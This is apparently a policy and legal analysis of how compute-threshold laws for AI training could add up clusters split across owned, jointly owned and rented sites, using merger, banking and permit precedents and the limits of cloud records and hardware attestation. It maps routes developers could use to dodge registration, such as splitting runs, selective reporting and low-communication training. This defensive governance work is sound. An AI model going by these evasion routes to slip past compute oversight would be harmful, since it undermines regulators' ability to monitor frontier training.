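The Justice Department alleged that the arrangement was an avoidance device and that Canon had become the real owner in March. Canon could not get its $6.1 billion back even if a competition authority blocked the deal, and it would gain or lose as the subsidiary's value changed. MS Holding would receive a fixed amount whatever happened. An independent owner in that position would have tried to take as much money out of the business as possible before Canon took over, but MS Holding collected only a small fraction of the profits as dividends.

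The department counted the violation as lasting from 17 March to 22 August 2016, when the waiting period on the corrected filings ended. At the $40,000 daily maximum then in force, those 159 days come to $6.36 million for each company. Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each and agreed to set up compliance programmes, according to the FTC's *Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million* (2019). They admitted nothing, and no US court ruled on how rule 801.90 applied to the deal.

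In June 2019, the European Commission fined Canon €28 million for carrying out part of the acquisition before notifying it and before receiving approval. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected Canon's challenge to the decision in May 2022.

### Canon's defence and the court's answer

Canon argued that it had not acquired control in March 2016. It obtained voting shares only in December, after every authority had approved the purchase, so in its view nothing had impeded the Commission's review. It also argued that nobody can partly carry out an acquisition of control without acquiring partial control, and that buying the options was not directly linked to the later change of control.

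The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-609/19 Canon v Commission* (2022) summarises the reply that the test is whether a step contributed to a lasting change of control, not whether it gave "partial control", because a company either has control or doesn't. The March deals met this test because they let Toshiba give up the business, let Canon pay for it irrevocably, and gave Canon sole power to decide who would eventually buy it.

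To decide whether the March and December steps belonged together, the court endorsed a test of economic purpose, which asks whether the parties would have made each deal on its own. They clearly would not have, because MS Holding could hardly have bought a $6.1 billion company for $900 without Canon's payment.

Canon's best defence is that it asked for approval and got it. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions in September 2016, as Hengeler Mueller (2022) recounts in a critical commentary, so the authorities found no harm to competition that the early payment could have caused. There was also an innocent reason to hurry, because Toshiba needed to repair its accounts. The companies told US officials that the review periods left too little time for an ordinary share purchase, but that explanation also showed that they had chosen the structure to get around those periods.

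The court's answer is stronger, because advance review achieves little if the seller has already left and the buyer has already paid. Canon could also have asked the Commission for permission to go ahead early, which the Regulation allows. The Commission had warned in its guidance since 2008 that it would treat "parking" a business with an interim buyer as the first step of the final purchase. Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues (2022) write in *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* that the judgment confirms that companies need express permission for such a structure.

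The penalties were small relative to the price of the deal, at about 0.08% for the US total and 0.5% for the European fine. A seller in Toshiba's position might consider that a reasonable cost for meeting its deadline. A compute law with fines on this scale could also fail to deter avoidance, since three sites with 40,000 H100s each contain chips worth about $3.75 billion at 2025 prices.

### The three sites under the two control tests

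Suppose the registration law in the three-site example added up all the computing capacity that one person controls. Site A would count toward the developer's total because the developer owns it. Whether the other sites count would depend on the law's test of control and the terms of the joint venture.

| Test and facts | Site B (45% joint venture) | Site C (rented) |
|---|---|---|
| US test; the developer appoints less than half the board | Separate | Separate |
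| US test; the developer appoints half the board | Counts with Site A | Separate |
| EU test; the developer can veto only a sale or closure | Probably separate | Separate |
| EU test; the developer can veto the budget or business plan | Counts with Site A | Separate |

Site B is a close call under both tests. Under the US test, one seat can decide the matter, because the developer has control if it can name three of six directors but not if it can name two of five. A developer that wanted to avoid registration could accept the smaller number. If the venture were a partnership, the official would look at the developer's rights to profits and assets instead of the board.

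The EU test is harder to avoid. A developer that depends on Site B for a third of its training run will probably want a say in the venture's budget, and a veto over the budget is enough to count as control. The drawback is uncertainty, because an official has to read the contract and judge how important each veto is.

Under joint control, the law must also settle how much of Site B to count. If it borrowed the European method and divided the capacity equally between the two owners, the developer would have Site A and half of Site B, about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which is still above the threshold. But the law should not copy the exclusion for dealings between a venture and its owners. That exclusion makes sense for revenue because it prevents double counting, but for computing it would leave out the work Site B does for the developer, which is the reason for adding the sites together.

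An avoidance rule like 801.90 would help only if the joint venture were an avoidance device. The Canon case suggests looking at who bears the risk. Site B's chips cost about $1.25 billion at 2025 prices, so a partner that paid for 55% of them has nearly $700 million at stake, whereas MS Holding had only about $900 at stake. If the partner had put in a token sum for a fixed return and the developer held an option to buy it out, the partner's role would look much more like MS Holding's.

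The General Court's question about economic purpose is harder to answer with certainty here than it was for Canon. The developer might well have rented Site C even without Site B, since 40,000 H100s are useful on their own. Separate parts of a computing project can each make commercial sense alone, so their existence is weaker evidence of a single plan.

Site C counts separately under both tests, although the developer uses all of it, because the developer has no shares in the cloud company and appoints none of its directors. The European definition mentions a right to use assets, but the Commission reads it narrowly. A contract qualifies only if it gives the customer control over the management and resources of a business and lasts a very long time. The Commission has accepted contracts of eight years and of 10 to 15 years, but thought three years too short in one case. A developer that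 took over a whole data-centre business for ten years, including its management, might therefore qualify, while one that rented chips for a single training run would not.

Proving that the developer rented Site C to escape registration would not change much either. If officials looked past the form of the deal, they would still find an ordinary rental, because the cloud company bears the loss if the chips fall in value and can rent them to someone else when the contract ends.

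An ownership test would instead add Site C to the cloud company's other data centres, even if they all did unrelated work for different customers. A large cloud company would always be above the threshold. Its registration would show how many chips it owns, but not that the developer was using 40,000 of them together with Sites A and B.

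## What cloud records and attested hardware can show about a divided cluster

An official who wants to count Sites A, B and C together because they do the same work needs evidence that they do. The developer has that evidence but may not want to share it. The two main technical sources outside the developer are cloud companies' customer records and statements signed by hardware.

### Cloud companies as reporting intermediaries

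Governments already require airlines to verify passengers' identities and banks to report large cash transactions. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed a similar role for cloud companies. These companies would help protect AI models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, check what customers report to the government, and refuse service to customers who break the rules.

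Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records for billing and maintenance. They know who the customer is, how many chips it rents and for how long, and they can measure power use and network traffic. From this, they can probably tell whether a large job is AI training and estimate how many operations it has used. They can't confirm what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without looking at its code and data.

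*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained on cloud records has identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Its accuracy falls when a customer spreads a job across several cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposed extending the duties planned under Executive Order 14110 to cover cloud companies' American customers as well as their foreign ones, but the order it built on has since been revoked.

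A cloud company's records also cover only its own machines. A developer that owns its data centre, as at Site A, has no cloud company to report on it. The proposal would cover companies that supply computing to themselves, so a developer could not exempt itself by calling its use internal. However, the developer would then be keeping the records about itself.

### A method for adding up cloud jobs

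Seferis and Fist propose a procedure for finding compute structuring in these records. It depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the training of a leading model.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can share key facts about large jobs, and who runs them, with each other or with a central body.
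- Developers want to finish training a model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist say that companies so far share such facts only partially, and that the main obstacle is political because several countries would have to coordinate. Given the assumption about time, the method only has to slow hidden training enough that the model would be out of date when finished, rather than prevent it. They estimate that training would have to take three years or more.

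The procedure first sorts jobs, counting as training any job that the customer declares to be training. For other jobs, the cloud company compares three figures with preset limits: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, or the pieces of a divided run would go unnoticed. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24. They argue that disguising a job doesn't defeat this test, because a customer can add misleading activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

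The next step is to add up each customer's flagged jobs in three ways: those that ran one after another, those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and both groups combined. If any sum reaches the legal threshold, or its average speed reaches the speed limit, officials inspect the customer.

Suppose a customer rents from three cloud companies over 90 days:

| Job | Days | Cloud company | Operations |
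|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–30 | X | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 31–60 | Y | 3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 61–90 | X | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 61–90 | Z | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Jobs 3 and 4 exchange a lot of data. Every job is above 10^24, so the cloud companies flag all four. Jobs 1, 2 and 3 run in sequence and total 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the legal threshold. Jobs 3 and 4 run in parallel and total 5 × 10^25, also below it. Only the sum of all four jobs, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds the threshold, and none of the three cloud companies can calculate that sum from its own records.

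The speed limit would probably catch this customer before anyone added up its computing use. Seferis and Fist give no figure for the limit, but say it should be low enough that nobody could train a leading model in under three or four years. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives an average of about 1.1 × 10^18 per second. Job 1 alone runs at about 1.2 × 10^19, eleven times as fast, so officials would inspect the customer.

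A limit that low also covers companies far from the frontier. About 1,800 H100s reach it at 30% utilisation, and such companies rent that many. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training. But far fewer companies can train a leading model than can keep 1,800 chips in use.

The sum for sequential jobs can also flag customers who haven't split up a training run, because the procedure doesn't check whether each job continues from the last. A customer that trained twenty unrelated models at 5 × 10^24 operations each would reach 10^26 and face an inspection. After a flag, an official would therefore still have to find out whether the jobs produced one model.

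### How much the method leaves unproved

Seferis and Fist base their conclusion on reasoning about how a developer might divide a run. They did not test the procedure on real cloud data, and they note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent the training of leading models. They also leave the limits on speed, bandwidth and data exchange for others to set.

The limit on data exchange is the hardest to set. One suggestion is to multiply the size of a leading model by the number of updates in its training, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude as a safety margin. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, one exchange is about 2 terabytes. Over 100,000 updates, that comes to 200,000 terabytes, and dividing by a thousand gives a limit of 200 terabytes. Low-communication training that cut the traffic by a factor of 500 would still move 400 terabytes,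 twice the limit. If better methods cut the traffic further, the limit would have to fall too, and a greater number of ordinary data transfers would exceed it.

Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parallel parts of a run exchange almost nothing. For example, a developer might train the "experts" that make up a model separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have reported doing this at small scale. Detection would be even harder if the parts could also be small. In that case, Seferis and Fist write, regulators might need hardware attestation.

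They also treat any exchange of data between a training job and the outside world as suspicious, because training normally happens inside one data centre. That is less true now that large developers openly train across sites. Traffic between sites is still good evidence that the sites are working together, which is all that must be shown under an aggregation rule that ignores purpose.

Kryś and colleagues are more pessimistic. They agree that cloud companies might detect a parallel run from how much data it exchanges and which internet addresses it contacts, but think this will be difficult unless the companies share information. In their 2025 paper, they judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly to reduce the risk. They also doubt that exchanges between sites will always leave a recognisable pattern. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes,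 and they think developers could probably disguise such traffic.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Seferis and Fist assume that cloud companies will share records and show what officials could do with them, while Kryś and colleagues doubt that the sharing will come soon enough. The evidence so far favors Kryś and colleagues. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described coordination between cloud companies as the main difficulty with customer checks.

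The assumption that fewer than ten companies matter is also less reliable for a divided run, because it counts only companies that could host an entire leading training run. More companies could host a part, and the smaller the parts, the more companies would have to share their records.

The procedure also adds up jobs separately for each customer. If the joint venture at Site B rents or runs machines under its own name, its jobs are recorded separately from the developer's. Someone has to decide that the two count as one customer before the computer can add their jobs together, so the method still needs an aggregation rule for companies.

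### What hardware can sign today

Some facts could come from a chip's signature rather than a cloud company's records. Manufacturers built this technique, called remote attestation, mainly for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret even from the company that owns the machine. Before sending sensitive data, the customer uses the signature to check that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its software.

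*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes how the check detects altered software. The chip signs its reports with a key derived partly from measurements of its firmware (its built-in software). Each report contains further measurements and the firmware and driver versions. The verifier compares each measurement with a list of approved values, and any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

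NVIDIA has gradually extended attestation from single chips to larger units. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, a log of updates to its attestation service, the service began with the H100 in July 2023. In October 2024 it gained a stable way to check several chips and the switches between them, and in January 2025 it added support for the newer Blackwell chips. Intel offers a service that combines evidence from the main processor and the NVIDIA chips in a server.

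The check on a whole server is the closest thing to a signed description of a cluster. It confirms that the chips and switches are genuine and that their layout "matches expected configuration", in the words of NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*. But it covers only one server, with eight chips and four switches all assigned to one customer, according to the software's page on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Site A's 40,000 H100s would fill 5,000 such servers. A regulator could collect a valid report from each, and none would show that the servers were connected to one another.

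In newer equipment, the unit is a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends confidential computing across 72 AI chips and 36 processors. The statement in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such protection doesn't yet work for several chips at once is therefore out of date. A site the size of Site A would still need more than 550 of these racks, and the three sites together three times as many.

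Network equipment can also attest that it is genuine and runs the expected firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several generations of network cards and a recent switch that can do this. For one of its switch systems, NVIDIA lists every component that signs a statement and what each statement covers. The statements cover firmware, start-up software and settings, but not which machines the switch connects.

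Such a record would be difficult to produce from the equipment alone. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Cluster management software has information about the wider cluster, but it is unclear whether a government could require operators to use it and stop them from tampering with it. Different data centres also use different products.

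Attestation is also harder to rely on in regulation than in commerce. A cloud customer and a cloud company usually both want it to work, but a regulator would be relying on chips in the building of the company it is checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a substantial gap between today's commercial systems and ones that could resist a government with physical access to the hardware.

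### Estimating a chip's location

A chip can't sign its own location reliably, but a server in a known place can estimate it from the time the chip's signed reply takes to arrive. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip's reply to a server arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of that server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this method as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. It cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

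CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that timing, backed by physical inspections, is the most workable way to check location. But it warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that policymakers have not considered enough. CSET assessed these checks as a way to generate leads on smuggled chips, which requires less precision than deciding whether two buildings are close enough to count as one site.

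Timing would separate Site A from Site C, because 900 kilometres adds about 9 milliseconds to a round trip. It would not separate Site A from Site B, because three kilometres adds only 0.03 milliseconds, which is easily lost in the normal variation of internet delays. A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. This is acceptable under export controls, where the owner wants to prove that a chip is near an approved site. Under a distance rule for clusters, the owner may want its sites to count as far apart, and a slow reply can't prove that they are.

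Location checks are already moving into commercial use. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and uses data from servers as well as communication delays. The deployment is smaller than the three-site example, and a manufacturer runs it to prevent smuggling, not to find out which sites work together.

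Customers may be able to produce some evidence without the manufacturer's help. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes software that runs inside an ordinary rented job and measures how long the chip takes to reach different parts of its memory. These delays differ between chip generations. On NVIDIA's B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon, crossing from one to the other takes an extra 15.5 nanoseconds. The software combines such measurements with network delays to produce a certificate of the chip's identity, type and rough location. This could help a customer catch a cloud company that misdescribes its chips. But the certificate covers only the layout inside a single chip, so it doesn't show which other chips are working on the same job.

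### Links and workloads: still mostly proposals

An aggregation rule would benefit most from two facts that hardware can't yet sign: which machines exchange data and what they are computing.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that would exchange data at high speed only with other approved chips. In one version, the manufacturer fixes the group in advance. In another, each chip checks the others' identities and a regulator can adjust the maximum number of chips. Either would give a cluster a boundary that someone could verify. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such on-chip restrictions as speculative. Low-communication training would also weaken them, since it can join separate groups over the slower links that the restrictions leave open. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find the boundary of one cluster, and that it may be harder to find out how many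 clusters share a training run.

The basic proposal for measuring workloads is a meter on the chip that counts operations and signs the total. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and data traffic, but NVIDIA designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

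A meter would still not show that two chips had worked on the same model. Under another proposal, firmware would regularly save a copy of the model's parameters and compute a hash, a short code that changes if any parameter changes. If a job began with parameters whose hash matched the end of an earlier job, an official would have strong evidence that the later job continued the earlier one. This too requires research, and officials would have to compare records from both sites.

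*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could not reliably verify treaty rules about computation in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The plan relies partly on installing special checking equipment in data centres, which may be quicker than waiting for a new generation of chips. It also assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Verification would therefore have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, making it a much bigger project.

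The position in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Fact | What the hardware supports now | What a regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware | Signed reports from chips, switches and network cards | Stronger protection against an owner with physical access |
| Configuration | A signed check of one server, with protection extending to one rack | A signed description of a whole site |
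| Links between servers or sites | Reports on each device's own firmware | A reliable map of which devices exchange data |
| Location | Estimates from the timing of signed replies | Wider use and finer precision |
| Workload | Counters that an owner may be able to alter | Secure meters and a way to link jobs to one model |

### Chips missing from a report

Even perfect attestation covers only the chips that take part. Suppose the developer submits reports from all 40,000 chips at Site A and describes them as its cluster. Every signature is valid, every chip is genuine, and the reported total of 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second is correct, but the reports leave out 80,000 chips that are training the same model.

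Checking Site A more often would not reveal the chips at other sites. A verifier can send a random number only to a chip it knows about, and the chips at Site A do not hold a full list of the others in the training run. O'Gara and colleagues call this problem selective reporting and conclude that a regulator needs to know which devices a cluster included before it can rely on measurements from them.

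Officials could check the reports against a registry of chips. The manufacturer would record each chip's identity when it left the factory, and owners would record later sales, moves and disposals. If the registry listed 120,000 chips and officials had reports from 40,000, they would know that 80,000 were unaccounted for. CSET recommends a similar arrangement for export controls, in which a single body knows where each chip is supposed to be, even if its owner changes several times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a registry as near-term and notes that it is easier to run because few factories make advanced chips.

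A registry would work best if the law required every registered chip to report at regular intervals, because a missing report would then be a reason to investigate. A missing report would not prove evasion, since chips also break, sit in storage or wait for installation. The registry would also have to cover chips sold before it began, whose owners might be hard to trace.

But a registry solves only part of the problem in the three-site example. If the cloud company registered and attested every chip at Site C, and the joint venture did the same at Site B, no chip would be missing from the registry. The developer's report would still leave out those two sites, and officials would need other evidence to connect them.

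### Facts that hardware cannot sign

A chip's attestation cannot show who owns it, because the chip's certificate comes from the manufacturer and stays the same when the chip is sold or rented. An owner could attach a signed statement of ownership, but the signature would prove only who made the statement, not whether it was true.

Attested hardware also cannot show contract terms, such as whether the developer can veto the joint venture's budget or whether the cloud company bears the loss if the chips fall in value. A cloud company's records can identify the customer who pays, but they may not show whether that customer is acting for someone else.

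The developer's purpose is even harder to establish. A complete and honest record of every operation would be identical whether the developer divided its chips to stay below the threshold or because it ran out of power.

### Evidence about the three sites

Site C would produce the most independent evidence, because a separate company owns it and keeps its own records. The cloud company knows the developer's name, the number of chips it rents and the length of the contract. At 30% utilisation, the site performs 10^24 operations in about 12 hours, so it would quickly meet Seferis and Fist's suggested limit for flagging a job. The company could also measure how much data leaves the site and where it goes. Large, regular exchanges with Site A would suggest a shared training run, although the company could not read the contents. The telecom carrier that provides the link might be able to confirm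 the volume.

Sites A and B are harder for an outsider to link, although they are much closer together. The fibre between them is private, so no carrier has records of its traffic. The developer runs Site A itself, and the joint venture may not be a cloud company required to report its customers. Timing measurements could show that both sites are in the same area, but not how far apart they are. An inspector could confirm the distance and the fibre by visiting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such visits as possible today, though labour-intensive.

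With the developer's cooperation, each site could prove today that its chips were genuine and that each server had the expected layout. That would support a count of about 40,000 H100s at each site. To prove that the sites were training one model, an official would also need network records from both ends, the developer's training logs or, eventually, signed records of the work. To apply a test of ownership or control to Site B, the official would also need the joint venture's agreement, because none of the technical evidence shows who can decide how many chips to install there.

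## Which aggregation rules would work for attested clusters

The laws on AI, cash, air pollution, power plants and mergers differ in what they add up, how they link the parts and who has to prove the link.

| Law | What it adds up | What links the parts | Time window | Does purpose matter? | Who decides or proves the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order on AI (revoked) | Computing capacity | One data centre with fast internal links | None | No | The reporting company |
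| EU AI Act | Operations | Contribution to one model | The model's whole development | No | The provider |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Operations; group revenue | One model; common control | All training; previous calendar year | No | The developer, or the state if it sues |
| Bank cash reports | Cash in, or cash out | "By or on behalf of" one person | One business day | No | The bank, from what it knows |
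| Bank structuring offence | Nothing; the splitting is the offence | A plan to evade a report | None | Yes | The prosecutor |
| Air permits | Potential emissions | Same industry, adjacent land, common control | One year; about three years for related projects | No | The permit authority |
| Small power plants | Generating capacity | Same energy source, affiliated owners, distance | None, though events within 12 months are evidence | No | A challenger, between one and ten miles |
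| US merger control | One buyer's holdings | A common ultimate parent | No limit on earlier holdings | Only under the avoidance rule | The competition agencies |
| EU merger control | Turnover | Corporate group; same buyer and seller | Two years | No | The European Commission |

Purpose matters in only two of these rows, and in both it supplements a total calculated regardless of purpose. The structuring offence supplements the banks' daily total, and the US avoidance rule supplements the ordinary count of a buyer's holdings. A compute law should likewise start with a sound rule for adding up compute, then add a purpose test for cases that rule misses.

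Most of these rules also leave the adding up to someone who can see all the parts. A bank sees the cash at all its branches, and a permit official can see the sites on a map. In the three-site example, only the developer sees all three sites, so a rule that is sound in principle may still rely on someone who can't see enough to add up the compute.

### Precise rules and open standards

A legislature can settle in advance what counts as one cluster, or it can state a general test and let officials apply it to each case afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) calls the first a rule and the second a standard. Lawmakers work out most of what a rule requires once, before it takes effect. Under a standard, each company has to predict what an official will decide, and the official has to work it out again in every case. Companies can learn more easily what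 a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it.

A clear line gives developers certainty, but it also lets them plan to stop just short of it. FERC's old one-mile rule for small power plants shows both effects. North American Windpower's *FERC Confirms ‘One-Mile Rule’ For Wind Energy Generating Facilities* describes a 2012 dispute over two facilities that shared a substation but had their generating equipment more than a mile apart. FERC refused a landowner's request for a hearing, and a hearing would have delayed the developer substantially. Other developers used the same certainty to space large projects just over a mile apart.

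A standard is harder to design around than a fixed rule, but it is also harder to rely on. The law firm HSF Kramer concedes in its guide to the US merger avoidance rule, *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), that the line is imprecise and partly a matter of "I know it when I see it". A developer about to sign a ten-year lease would want more certainty. Developers can also still act strategically under a standard. They know their own costs and reasons far better than any official does, so they can put their effort into preparing favourable evidence instead of deciding where to place their chips.

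Lawmakers have more than these two options, because they can choose how detailed a law is separately from when its content is decided (Kaplow 2012, *General Characteristics of Rules*). The one-mile rule was easy to exploit mainly because it was simple. A legislature can write a detailed rule in advance that covers ownership, rental and shared work, and companies would still know how it applies to them before they build.

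Detailed rules go out of date, though. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal proxy stops serving its purpose because of careless drafting or new technology. The 2023 order's link-speed threshold of 100 gigabits per second is a likely example, since low-communication training works over much slower connections.

The kind of law to use should depend on how often someone has to apply the test. A cloud company may have to classify thousands of customers every day, so it needs a rule that a billing system can apply. Only a few developers come near 10^20 operations per second, so officials can study their unusual arrangements one at a time.

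### Nearness and network speed

Proximity is the easiest link between sites to check but the least useful one for computing. The distance rules for air permits and small power plants would fail for data centres because fibre makes it cheap to put a site beyond the distance limit. A distance test would become even weaker if leading training runs stopped being physically detectable, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns could happen within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

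Distance should not be part of the definition, though it can help inspectors decide where to look. The main advantage of a distance test is that it limits which sites are counted together, whereas a test of network connections may take in much of the industry. But a test of control and use also sets a limit, and it excludes an unrelated neighbour while including a distant site that does the same work.

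A minimum link speed is no better, because a high minimum exempts low-communication training and a low one covers many ordinary business connections. Without a signed map of the network, a regulator would also have to rely on the operator's diagrams.

There is still a fair argument for considering the network, because chips with no useful connection can't train a model together, and adding them up overstates what their owner can do. This would seldom matter at a threshold of about 50,000 H100s, since few companies own that many chips spread across sites too poorly connected for joint training. Actual traffic between two sites is more informative than the cable's rated speed and should count as evidence of joint training.

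### Common control

The common-control rule transfers well to attested clusters because it doesn't depend on distance or cables, and lawyers have decades of experience with it. The evidence comes from share registers, joint-venture agreements and, if a government sets one up, a chip register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chip owners and locations, updated at every sale, as highly feasible in less than a year.

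Ownership tests fail most often when an owner's stake is just below the percentage that counts. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer wanted to buy Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. It bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million reporting threshold at the time. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more. No partner held 50%, so under the merger rules the partnership had no parent, and nobody reported its purchases. Beazer later bought out the institutions on terms agreed beforehand. As HSF Kramer recounts, the government called the partnership an avoidance device, and Beazer paid a $760,000 penalty. Similarly, if a data centre had three owners and none held 50%, its compute might not count towards any owner's total.

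A broader test, such as the EU's decisive influence, would narrow that gap but make the rule somewhat less certain. The legislature could also follow EPA's approach and look only at the decisions that matter for computing, which are how many chips to install and what they compute.

The most serious objection to a common-control rule is that it adds up unrelated work. Suppose a holding company owns a carmaker and a drug company, each with 30,000 H100s. Together they have a capacity of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the threshold, even if the two businesses have never worked together. But the parent could use both sets of chips to train one model, and a capacity threshold applies to what hardware can do, whether or not anyone is training on it. That is a good enough reason to make the holding company register, but a poor one for making it conduct safety evaluations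 of a model that doesn't exist.

### Control by contract or use

Merger law and air-permit law both leave out Site C, which the developer rents in full but doesn't own. The phrase "on behalf of" in the banking rules comes closest to covering the site. There is also fairly good evidence of who uses it, because rental contracts, bills and customer checks all name the customer.

The difficulty is deciding which licences are exclusive. In December 2025 NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired many of its key employees. The FTC's merger office doesn't treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset, so the deal went ahead without a merger filing. Two senators suggested that the deal might breach the avoidance rule. HSF Kramer disagrees, because Groq still operates and can license the technology to others. But it accepts that a licence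 can be exclusive in fact even if the contract calls it non-exclusive.

A compute law would have the same problem if it counted a site toward a customer's total only when that customer had all of it, because a customer with 95% of the site would add nothing. The remedy is to count chips instead of sites, so that a customer with sole use of 38,000 of the site's 40,000 chips adds 38,000 to its total.

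Cloud companies might object that they can't keep recalculating as rentals change by the hour, but they already measure usage for billing, and only customers with thousands of chips could affect the result. They can't add in a customer's chips at other cloud companies by themselves, so the customer has to do that.

### Joint work on one training run

This link best fits the reason for having thresholds, since a model is equally capable whether its chips had one owner or five. It needs a definition of a training run, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a usable one, which covers any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Under this definition, a site that generates attempts for reinforcement learning is part of the run, but a site that only tests finished versions is not, because nothing there changes the parameters.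 The definition is less helpful for a site that prepares training data.

Proof is the weak point, because hardware can't yet sign a record of its work. Scher and colleagues warn that even once it can, owners could get around remote checks if inspectors don't know where the chips are, for instance by not updating the firmware.

Joint work is a workable link, provided that the developer has the main duty and the law doesn't wait for perfect technical proof. A duty nobody can check falls only on honest companies. Income tax has the same problem, because taxpayers know more about their income than the state does. Tax authorities therefore require records and compare each return with separate reports from employers and banks. The owners of Sites B and C could supply equivalent reports.

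### Choosing a time window

The right period depends on the kind of threshold. For a capacity threshold, the sum should include only chips in use or available at the same time, because adding together the three sites when a developer uses them one after another would produce a cluster of 120,000 chips that never existed. A threshold on total operations has to cover the whole development of the model, as it does in Europe.

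The capacity sum should apply every day. If it applied only on the date of a quarterly return, a developer could rent a large cluster after one return and give it up before the next. Billing records and regular signed reports from the chips would supply the daily figures.

A company might object to having a duty because of one unusual day. But during a three-day grace period, the three sites could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation, which is more than the European threshold for a whole model. It would be better to keep the daily test and make the form short.

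### Which way a presumption should point

FERC and FinCEN both start with a presumption of separateness. Norton Rose Fulbright's *PURPA overhauled* explains that, for small power plants in the middle band, a utility that disagrees has to show that the plants share common characteristics. That approach wouldn't suit computing, because the developer holds most of the evidence and no outsider has a utility's financial reason to challenge the presumption.

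A compute law should therefore presume joint training once a regulator has shown specific evidence of it, such as large, repeated data exchanges between two sites that are both training models. The developer must be able to rebut the presumption, since it might only have been copying backups or moving a large dataset.

In practice, developers would meet this requirement by proving what each site did, using logs of which job produced which model. That answers the objection they may raise, that they are being made to prove a negative. They could also offer this proof early. Taft's *Revision of PURPA Regulations in FERC Order 872* notes that a power developer can answer an expected challenge in advance. Similarly, a compute regulator could rule on a planned connection before anyone builds it.

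### How narrow an avoidance clause should be

An avoidance clause covers gaps that the drafters of the main rule missed. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives an example from merger law. A company owns twenty hardware stores, each separately incorporated, and agrees to sell them all to one buyer. The two sides sign five contracts of $12 million each, all below the reporting threshold, and complete them on five successive days. The rule that adds earlier purchases to later ones doesn't combine these sales, because each group of stores has left the seller's control by the time of the next sale. Officials disregard the separate contracts and treat them as one sale.

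After the Canon case, the FTC's staff reduced the avoidance test to whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. This test is useful for divided clusters. A developer that splits its chips because Site A has no more power would gain the same electricity if it registered, while one that puts chips in a shell company's name gains only by avoiding registration. The FTC also counts a device that merely delays a filing as avoidance, and a compute law needs the same provision because a run can finish in weeks.

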